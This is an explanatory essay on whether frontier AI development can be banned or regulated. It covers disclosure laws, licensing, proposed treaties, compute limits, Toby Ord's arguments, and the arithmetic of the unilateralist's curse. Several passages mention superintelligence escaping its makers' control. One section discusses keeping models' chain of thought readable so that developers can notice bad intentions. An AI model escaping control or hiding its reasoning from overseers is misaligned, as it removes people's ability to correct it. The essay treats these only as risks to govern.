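# Can AI development be governed when a few actors could defy a ban and regulation conflicts with profit or national interest?

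## What it means to ban or regulate a technology

Governments regulate a technology by setting rules for who may develop, own, sell or use it, and on what terms. They regulate medicines, aircraft, nuclear power and broadcasting, and ban a smaller number of technologies outright, including biological weapons. Since 2023 a growing number of scientists, legislators and campaigners have called for artificial intelligence (AI) to be regulated or banned, with proposals ranging from mandatory reporting to a worldwide prohibition. People disagree about whether the stricter rules could hold, because a few actors might defy them and because companies and states gain from the work that the rules would restrict.

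Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and analyse images, whereas older systems each did one job. Several leading companies intend to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### From disclosure to a permanent ban

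The lightest rules require developers to report what they are doing. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all provide for periodic reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts what developers could report about models they run in-house into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A reporting duty doesn't stop anything by itself, and the information it gives a regulator matters only if the regulator has other powers.

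A government can tighten developers' obligations in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which a company at first only notifies the government of a large training run, the computation that produces a model. Later it might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants already do. Eventually it might need approval before starting. Some American bills fall between notification and approval. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which is before the U.S. Congress, would set up government testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Scripps News describes two more bills in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would provide for independent audits and give the government power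 to intervene, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to remain able to shut down their most powerful models.

Licensing makes an activity unlawful until the state approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this "approval regulation" and takes American aviation, drug and nuclear regulators as its models. The aviation authority, for instance, certifies the design of an aircraft and then, separately, the manufacture of copies. For AI, the paper considers requiring approval at three points: before training, before a developer releases a model for download, and before it gives outside customers access to a model kept on its own machines. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports a similar approach. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he thinks it reasonable to prohibit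 a project from proceeding unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards, and notes that companies currently face nothing close to this.

A ban forbids developing or using a technology, whereas the rules described so far set conditions on it. A moratorium is a ban that stays in force until somebody decides to lift it. A pause is a halt after which people expect development to resume. Licensing can have the same effect as a ban, because development stops if no applicant can meet the licensing standard.

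People mix these terms freely in public debate. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, an open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The bill announced there applies the word "moratorium" to an input to AI development. Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards against the dangers of AI.

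*Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a lasting global moratorium from measures that slow development. A moratorium needs agreement between the great powers and strict enforcement, and it has to keep working as methods of building AI change. Slowing can begin with one country and ordinary safety law, and each measure helps even if others are not adopted. One reader objected that an indefinite moratorium would end in a halt to science generally or in constant surveillance of every computer, because superintelligence gets easier to build as other knowledge advances. Another answered that the moratorium could last as long as enforcement improves faster than evasion, but neither could say how long that would be.

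In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined several of these instruments in one bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and review procedures in place. After that, Scripps News reports, any advanced model would need federal approval before release. Individuals who break the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the charter that allows them to operate. The sponsors call the ban permanent, meaning it has no end date and no condition for lifting it, though a later Congress could still repeal it.

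A ban or regulation needs someone who can enforce it. Within a country, the state does this, but Carlsmith points out that there is no equivalent between countries, so treaties, inspection agencies and export controls have to take its place.

### Development, possession and use

Prohibitions also differ in which acts they forbid. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade only the use of biological weapons, so its parties could still develop and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention closed that gap in 1975. Its parties, now 189 states, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain such weapons, to destroy or convert those they have, and not to transfer them, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The later protocol on blinding laser weapons is narrower, since it forbids using or transferring them but not testing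 them.

A ban on use suits a technology that does harm when somebody decides to use it, but people who want to prohibit superintelligence fear that a system could escape its makers' control, perhaps before anyone has put it to use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty based on this concern. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty's first article forbids developing superintelligence as well as deploying it. It also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

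The draft restricts possession of hardware. Nobody could keep more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips provide, unless the chips were in a monitored facility. Existing models could stay in service. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that people could keep ChatGPT under a ban on further development, though it would change less often.

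### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a prohibition dates from 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a text of a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and attaches two conditions, both of which must hold before anyone lifts it:

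1. researchers must have reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. the development must also have "strong public buy-in".

The Statement on Superintelligence would ban the development of superintelligence, but it does not mention possession, use or existing models. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI research, signed the statement along with five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and Prince Harry. The number of signatories later passed 71,000.

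By the definitions above, this is a moratorium, because it has conditions for ending. Press reports called it a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading fits the first condition well but the second less well, because the public could withhold consent from a system that scientists thought safe. The text leaves open who would judge either condition and how governments would enforce the prohibition in the meantime.

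It is also hard to define what a ban would cover. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether states have reason to accept a moratorium, notes that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which, read literally, covers AI much less capable than the Statement describes. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector cannot safely wait to observe that, so their draft, like several of the bills, relies on something that can be counted in advance.

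### How a frontier model comes to exist

Regulators can count compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations or in chips. Compute matters because of how developers make a model, a process that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model is a network of simple units joined by connections of differing strength, and the training algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes a mistake. A second round, post-training, uses narrower data and rewards for good answers to fit the model for its tasks. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that record the strength of each connection.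 Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Each input is a possible point of control, but chips are the easiest to control. Frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and their supply chain is concentrated, which is why most proposals for detecting a secret project begin with chips. The training run is the next point of control. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. That ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The limit on unmonitored chips reinforces the ceiling. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a developer who stayed within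 the limit would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations and about two centuries to reach the 10^26 of the Risk Evaluation Act.

Data is harder to control because so much of it comes from the open internet, although copyright and privacy law can restrict what developers use. Researchers matter because they find ways to get more from the same amount of compute, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some AI research as well, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. Limits on research are more intrusive than limits on what people can buy, and harder to verify.

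Control is weakest once a model's weights exist. Some developers publish theirs as "open-weight" models that anyone can download, and no authority can recall every copy. Even if a developer keeps the weights private and only sells access, others can train a smaller model on the larger one's answers. This technique is called distillation, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who needed as few as 1,000 examples for it. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it spreads existing abilities to people who could never have paid for the original training.

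### Four kinds of actor who might defy a ban

A rogue actor is a state, company, group or person that builds a technology in defiance of a ban. The term covers very different cases.

A great power, in practice the United States or China, has the companies, chips and intelligence services to run a frontier project, and no higher authority can compel it to stop. Its motives are military advantage and fear of a rival. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former British minister, argues for a treaty in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He grants that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage, but replies that they could also lose control of their own military systems. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States halted development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months.

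A smaller state is likely a couple of years behind the two leaders, by the same estimate. It depends on imported chips, and others can threaten it with sanctions or offer it access to AI in return for compliance. It may still defy a ban for security or prestige. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. A government might also shelter AI developers for the investment they bring.

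A company may have experienced researchers and trained model weights that a government lacks. It wants profit and fears its competitors. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Of the four, a company is the easiest to punish, because courts can reach its offices, bank accounts and executives. This no longer holds if its own government wants the work to continue, because the case is then one of state defiance.

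A small group or an individual cannot afford to train a frontier model from scratch. Sixteen H100s alone cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Such actors would more plausibly start with open or stolen weights and modify them. Their motives are the hardest to predict, since they might act out of conviction, curiosity or criminal intent, and deterrents designed for governments and firms may not work on them. As methods improve and costs fall, more people could try.

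Disbelief in the danger can be a factor in all four. Carlsmith observes that an actor who does not think the danger is real may press ahead whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

### Three obstacles

Rules on frontier AI face three obstacles, and the stricter the rule, the more each of them matters. First, a few determined actors may build the technology despite a ban, which is why the philosopher Toby Ord has doubted that banning a dangerous technology can keep it from existing. Second, companies and states can gain revenue, military strength or standing relative to rivals by building it, so those with the most power to accept a rule often have the most to lose from it. Third, an industry can fund research into the risks of its own products. When it does, some of the evidence legislators use to decide whether a rule is necessary comes from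 those the rule would restrain.

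## Ord's argument about bans, and how his view has developed

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, studies existential risks, meaning events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at about one in six, with AI the largest single contributor at one in ten. He also wrote there that it "may be too difficult to prevent the development of a risky technology". He explained some of his reasons in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview that the careers charity 80,000 Hours published that March.

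### The argument of 2020

Put in order, Ord's reasons make an argument in five steps:

1. A dangerous technology also brings gains, so people are under pressure to build it.
2. The evidence about its dangers is incomplete, so informed people disagree about how large the risk is.
3. Those who think the risk small are the ones who go ahead, and they don't need anyone else's agreement.
4. As the technology gets cheaper and easier, more people can build it, and the chance grows that one of them is reckless or malicious.
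5. So a ban will not stop everyone.

Ord's own wording of the last step is more cautious, since he wrote only that prevention "may" be too difficult.

The first three steps come from his answer to the claim that nobody will finish building AI if it looks dangerous enough. He replied that governments built nuclear weapons knowing what they could do, and that some of the analysis behind later arsenals counted the prospect of mutual destruction as an advantage. He worried more that the danger of AI would never be obvious. A rational person might conclude from the arguments that the chance of disaster is 20%, and some people would accept that risk. Others would estimate 50% or 2%, and those with low estimates would act on their own, under economic, social or military pressure.

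In this account, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, even if no one has bad intentions. Researchers call this effect the unilateralist's curse. Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that a 2% risk from AI calls for much the same response as a 10% risk. On his view, then, an optimist who goes ahead may be wrong even by their own estimate of the risk.

Ord made the fourth point about biology. Work that once took a Nobel laureate is within the reach of students a few years later. He put the delay at about one year for the gene-editing tool CRISPR and for gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. Each time, the pool of people able to do the work grows, perhaps by a factor of thousands or millions, and becomes more likely to include someone who wants to kill everybody. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over the century,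 and guessed that small groups with that aim account for more of the risk than states do.

Steps 3 and 4 therefore concern different people. An optimist may change course when the evidence changes, but someone who wants a catastrophe will not, and better evidence of danger may even attract them. Wiblin cited an example from the book, in which Japan began its biological weapons programme before the Second World War partly because other powers had thought such weapons worth outlawing.

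Ord cited the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that countries don't always obey bans, since the Soviet Union broke it for many years after signing. He was glad to have the treaty but called it grossly underfunded, with a budget about the same as an average McDonald's restaurant's. He also noted that inspectors find it harder to rule out biological work than nuclear work. The Soviet case shows that a country can break a treaty that has almost no means of enforcement, but it is weaker evidence about how a well-funded treaty would do.

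### When a leak is fatal

A ban's failure to stop everyone matters only if a single violation is enough to do the damage, so the argument needs that premise too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed this in 2002, in a passage that the scientist Nielsen (2024) quotes and criticises in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. He argued that a rule some people break may still be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because the harm depends on the total amount released. But a single breach could end everything if the technology were destructive microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild.

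Bostrom also limited his claim to a world of many independent powers with little surveillance, and to technologies "that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". Frontier AI does not currently fit that description, because it relies on some of the most complex factories ever built.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed past attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to nuclear weapons. He found that no ban had been watertight, which supports a similar limit. Bans tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, few people wanted it, and one authority could decide and enforce. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology in small, cheap facilities, the incentives were strong, and many parties had a say.

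Frontier AI is a mixed case by these criteria. Its infrastructure is large and visible, but a great many people want it and no single authority can decide for the world. Sandberg is pessimistic mainly about "lightweight" technologies. He expects somebody to develop the deadly ones eventually, regardless of the law, because any large group of people contains some outliers.

### Speeding up protection instead

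In *The Precipice*, Ord concluded that even if nobody can reliably stop a dangerous technology, humanity might reduce existential risk by developing protective technologies faster relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom had named this strategy differential technological development in 2002. He defined it as slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

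Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues sort the technologies involved into four categories. Risk-increasing technologies do gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. Defensive technologies, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, protect people from a risky technology without changing it. Substitutes, such as low-emission energy, give similar benefits with less risk.

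Sandberg uses a counterfactual to illustrate the value of developing technologies in a better order. Long sea voyages didn't have to come before vaccines. Had vaccines come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that Europeans brought.

The strategy suits a world where someone will always defect. A ban on a technology that could kill everyone works only if every capable actor complies, but a vaccine needs only one successful developer and enough people willing to make and use it. A government can fund such work without a treaty. For that reason, Sandberg favours developing protective technologies, although he accepts that slowing risky ones can matter too.

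It works less well when people cannot tell the protective technology from the dangerous one. Nielsen gives several examples. Ronald Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles looks defensive, but a country that feels safe from retaliation may be readier to strike first. A device connecting the brain to a computer might help people keep up with advanced AI, or give a company or government power over their minds. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think it is obvious how to classify such cases, yet classify them in opposite ways.

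AI is the hardest case. A system that can find software flaws can help the owner fix them or help a thief break in, and one that can do AI research can work on safety or on building a more powerful successor. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, but he has come to think it at least plausible that protection will require superintelligence, which he finds unsettling.

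In such cases nobody can speed up the protection without speeding up the danger. Developers can still choose how much effort to put into safety research, so part of the strategy is still possible. But much of the rest is the other half of Bostrom's definition, slowing the dangerous technology, which again raises the question of whether restrictions can work.

### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

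Several writers think the people a restriction most needs to reach will ignore it. Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, a paper on near-term threats from algorithms and AI, concludes that licensing and moratoriums on development are unlikely to accomplish much, particularly because bad actors can ignore them. *Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American free-market think tank, divides the risks into accidents and deliberate misuse. It argues that public debate focuses on machines running out of control and neglects malicious people, whom it considers the more pressing threat.

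The objection is strongest where the bad actor already has the tool. Byrd is largely concerned with faked recordings, scams and manipulation on social media, and a swindler who has downloaded a voice-cloning program needs no further help from its developer. But criminals who cannot afford to train a frontier model depend on a large company to build one first, so a rule that stops the company also limits what they can later steal, copy or modify. Byrd's ratings of countermeasures are consistent with this, since they include a middle grade for measures that work against poorly resourced offenders but fail against determined, well-funded ones.

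Nielsen replies to Bostrom that the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar, but he still benefits from having them. He also cites nuclear power, which opponents never got banned everywhere. He thinks it plausible, though, that they stopped or long delayed certain reactor types by making them expensive to develop. If so, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on law and public feeling. Investors value a frontier model according to what its owner will be allowed to do with it.

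The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the same case using examples of ordinary regulation. The United States closely controls drugs, housing, nuclear power and broadcasting, and every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. The writers think much of this regulation does harm, but they cite it to show that societies can hold back technologies with large benefits. They find it absurd to do so everywhere except where everyone's life is at stake. However, these are all cases of a state governing people within its own borders, whereas a state that restricts AI may fear losing a strategic advantage to a rival such as China.

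An imperfect lock is worth having partly because most burglaries are survivable. Even where one breach would be fatal, an imperfect ban can buy time. Suppose, for illustration, that without a ban there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds the dangerous system, and that a ban cuts this to 2%. Over ten years, the ban lowers the chance from about 65% to about 18%. Over a century, the chance with the ban is still about 87%. Such a ban would be valuable if people used the extra years to make the technology safe or tighten enforcement, but otherwise it would only postpone the disaster.

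### The moratorium Ord favoured in July 2026

Ord recalls that around 2011, long before he wrote *The Precipice*, he wondered whether there should be a moratorium on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Hardly anyone would discuss forbidding it, because nobody could do it yet. In Forethought's 2025 podcast *Inference scaling, AI agents, and moratoria*, he discussed what past scientific moratoria might show about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. He set out his current position in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*.

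Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because calling for a pause implies that everyone wants to reach superintelligence, only a little later. He compares a moratorium to a parent ruling out skydiving, who might reconsider if their child produced good evidence that it was safe. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he read its "at least 6 months" as lasting until the world was making an effort that matched the stakes.

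Ord's case relies heavily on that idea of matching effort to stakes. It comes from the Asilomar principles, a statement on AI that he signed along with the heads of several leading AI companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, and Ord sees nothing like a wartime effort to avoid it. He also objects to building superintelligence on grounds of legitimacy, because it could bind all future generations. He argues that at least half of humanity should think it a good idea first, and most people have not yet considered it.

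Asked where the line should go, he said he didn't know, and offered several candidates:

- **A ceiling.** Developers would stop at a chosen level of capability, well above that of today's systems.
- **A speed limit.** Capability could rise only by a certain amount each year.
- **A cap on automated research.** Each company could spend only so many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, on having AI do AI research.

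The cap would be somewhat arbitrary, but Ord thinks it would be fairly easy to check, at least in Western companies. He likes limits on compute for the same reason. Forbidding recursive self-improvement altogether would be harder, because companies already use AI to write the code for new AI, and many cases would be borderline. He suggests that a panel of five judges could settle those by majority vote, much as courts settle unclear law.

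The ceiling and the speed limit both depend on a good measure of capability, and Ord doubts that one exists. Later in the interview he points out that nobody knows what score on any current test would correspond to AGI, even if the trend in scores continued perfectly. A regulator can count tokens, but a fixed cap on them would allow more capable systems as methods improve, as would a fixed compute limit.

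### How a moratorium could backfire

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord on both occasions, raised three worries with him. First, a moratorium that came too early might look like a false alarm, and the backlash could make it harder to impose one when the danger was real. Second, factories would keep producing chips during the moratorium, so progress would leap ahead once it ended. Third, companies that had been behind would catch up with the leaders at the permitted limit, leaving more companies ready to race.

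Ord accepted that any of this could happen. On the first worry, he thinks a moratorium is at least as likely to get easier to keep with time. Investors who had bet on unlimited progress would write off their losses, others would stop making such bets, and the public would get used to the rule. On the second, governments could extend the restriction to the machines that make the chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, and Nielsen reports that a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. Ord's reply is weaker on the problem of companies crowding at the limit. A moratorium without an end date might help a little, since a company has less reason to prepare for a restart that may never come.

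Any moratorium would need both the United States and China to take part. Ord thinks an agreement between them not to build superintelligence is credible in the long run, though an agreement on recursive self-improvement may be harder to reach soon. His main reason is that the danger will become easier to see. In early 2020 he followed the COVID-19 figures closely and cancelled a book tour about two weeks before the decision would have been obvious to anyone. If AI improves gradually, he expects the danger to become similarly obvious to political leaders, who will no longer need to extrapolate from weaker systems and will be motivated enough by wanting their children to live. He also rejects the main alternative, in which one country builds superintelligence first and disarms the other, because it would invite a pre-emptive attack.

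Each country would need proof that the other was complying. Ord's favourite precedent is how the United States and the Soviet Union disposed of nuclear bombers: they sawed the aircraft in half and dragged the pieces apart where the other side's reconnaissance could see them. He imagines the two countries each taking a million advanced chips to Geneva, testing the other's, and then destroying them all or handing them to an international body. This would prove that both had given up chips, but inspectors would still have to look for any that either had hidden.

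Ord considers a successful ban a serious possibility worth working for, but he does not predict that it will happen. He thinks a deliberate decision to hold back, backed by some kind of treaty, gives at least a 10% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2040.

### Removing the wish to build

Laws and inspections are meant to stop people from doing what they want to do. Ord believes that AI researchers underrate the alternative of changing what people want. Between about 1880 and 1920, he says, intellectuals of every kind assumed that humanity would redesign its own heredity once it could. Scientists now have much of the necessary knowledge, but almost none use it to clone people or breed superior ones. This is because most researchers came to think such work wrong, not because inspectors were placed in every laboratory.

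Ord also points out that an economist who assumed people act only in their own interest would not have expected men to share the vote with women. He adds that concern for the environment was barely part of ordinary morality until the 1960s, and he remembers a children's book from that time in which the animals cheerfully bulldoze a wilderness to build a road to a factory.

For AI, Ord would begin with a norm against making models' reasoning unreadable. Current models work through problems in a "chain of thought", a readable record of intermediate steps that gives developers a chance to notice bad intentions. Ord thinks a method that improved performance but made these records unreadable might be the most harmful research ever done. He sees the beginnings of a norm against it at the leading companies and thinks each year without a violation strengthens it, as happened with the taboo on using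 nuclear weapons. Companies could turn the norm into a formal agreement, perhaps one that released them if somebody else broke it first.

Unlike a ban, a norm of this kind could reduce the number of people who would defect if they had the chance. Sandberg notes that researchers are easier to influence than criminals, since they mostly work openly and want funding and a good reputation. But he thinks human cloning stayed rare because very few people wanted it. Ord would say that moral change partly explains that low demand. Even so, cloning never offered anyone the revenue or military power that AI does, so its rejection is a weak test of whether norms can hold against large rewards. Norms in human genetics have also been broken, as when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos in defiance of the consensus. Wiblin raised a similar possibility for AI, in which one unconcerned researcher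 publishes a technique for unreadable reasoning and everyone else then feels at a disadvantage without it.

### Whether the two positions conflict

Most of what Ord said in 2026 limits his 2020 argument without contradicting it. The fourth step, about technologies that spread to ever more people, concerned biology. Frontier AI has not spread that way, because the only way developers know to build powerful general systems is through what Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* calls "truly massive computations". Governments can find and bargain with the few actors who can afford such computations. Norms weaken the first step, since fewer people will feel pressure to build something their colleagues think shameful.

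The second step also changes. In 2020 Ord remarked that new evidence can most change estimates of the risks that are most uncertain. If increasingly powerful systems provide that evidence, people's estimates should converge, leaving fewer extreme optimists to go ahead alone.

Ord's 2020 and 2026 views conflict on one point. In 2020 he warned against relying on people to refuse to build something once its danger is obvious, citing nuclear weapons. In 2026 he relies on a version of that idea when he predicts that frightened leaders will agree to stop. The two cases differ because a government controls its nuclear weapons and can hope never to suffer from them, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its makers along with everyone else. But that threat deters only leaders who expect to lose control. A president who trusts the country's engineers to keep the system obedient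 will see it as a weapon, and the reasoning that led governments to build nuclear arsenals will apply again.

His newer position also assumes that leaders will have time to learn from intermediate systems, though Ord concedes that recursive self-improvement might carry AI from impressive to uncontrollable before they could react. The cost of computing stops small groups from building a dangerous system only while doing so takes a data centre. If better methods ever let a few people do it with ordinary hardware, AI would be in the position Ord described for biology in 2020, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would no longer be enough.

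## Why one willing actor can be enough: the arithmetic

Whether a ban fails depends on how many actors could build the forbidden technology and how much each wants to. If any one of them can build it alone, a small chance that each will defy the ban can add up to near certainty that at least one will. The same arithmetic shows how much a ban can achieve even if it doesn't stop everyone.

### The highest estimate decides

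*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty advanced countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, which cools the climate for everyone. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which leads groups to take too often the steps that any one member can take alone.

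In the model, N agents consider a step whose true value, V*, none of them knows. Each agent sees V* plus a random error and acts if the total is above zero. When V* is negative, an agent acts wrongly only if its error is larger than −V*, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and the step would do one unit of harm. A single agent then acts about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty.

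This can happen even when every agent in the model wants what is best for all and is as likely to estimate too low as too high. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth, even as the average gets closer to it. Economists call this effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay.

Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm". The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce a bomb, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared Germany was working on one and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

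The curse can also block a good step. If a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it, the government most pessimistic about the treaty decides whether it takes effect. An AI ban that needed unanimous ratification would face the curse twice, since one government could keep it from taking effect and one developer could later defy it.

### Remedies for actors who mean well

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can pool their evidence, correct their own estimates, or leave the decision to the group.

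To correct its estimate, an agent asks what the step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because its own choice only makes a difference in that case. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of fifteen scientists deciding whether to publish a risky paper, each with a 75% chance of judging it correctly. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their own judgement, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will publish it. If they correct for the curse, each scientist who favours publishing does so only about 15% of the time, which lowers the chance to about 43%. A majority vote lowers it to under 2%.

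Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person able to take the step may decide, the group makes no more mistakes than one person would. Bostrom and colleagues prefer that people defer to existing laws or hold a vote, though they note that national laws can move the problem from individuals to countries, because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid.

Deciding who votes is difficult too. A vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but thought the project too dangerous to begin. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this fault.

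The principle might also have silenced some useful dissenters. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They answer that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who turned out to be right than those who turned out to be wrong, and that a wider electorate might have backed him.

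Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already solve the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups.

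These remedies work on people who want the common good but have misjudged it. They do little about a company that expects to profit or a group that wants a catastrophe, because neither is making that mistake. A ban has to reduce the number of such actors who can build the banned systems, or make them less willing to.

### The chance that at least one actor builds

The same calculation works whatever an actor's motive. Let n be the number of actors who could build a technology, and p the chance that any given one does. Each holds back with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one builds is

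1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each capable actor independently has a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five actors and 88% with twenty, even though each one will probably hold back. Suppose a ban cuts the number of capable actors from twenty to five by restricting a scarce input, and cuts each one's chance of going ahead from 10% to 2% by punishing offenders. The chance that at least one goes ahead then falls from 88% to about 10%. These figures are invented, but they show how the two effects combine.

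| Capable actors | Chance that each builds | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |

Either change alone leaves a large risk, but together they reduce it from 88% to about 10%. Even then, five actors could build the technology, and any of them might. The last step of Ord's 2020 argument, that a ban will not stop everyone, is true in every row of the table, including the one where the ban has removed most of the danger.

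Frontier AI may have fewer capable actors than any row of the table lists. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) predicts that only well-resourced states will be able to run the first superintelligence project, meaning the United States with its allies and possibly China. With only two actors, the number can hardly be reduced, so the risk depends mostly on how willing each is to build. If each is 50% likely to build, there is a 75% chance that at least one does. If each is 2% likely to, the chance is about 4%.

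### The delay a ban can buy

A continuing risk is easier to judge by how long disaster takes to arrive. Suppose the percentages in the table cover a decade. Without the ban, the chance that somebody builds the technology is then about 19% a year, and the cumulative chance passes 50% in a little over three years. With the ban, the yearly chance is about 1%, and the cumulative chance takes about 69 years to pass 50%. The wait is roughly twenty times as long because there are a quarter as many actors, each about a fifth as willing.

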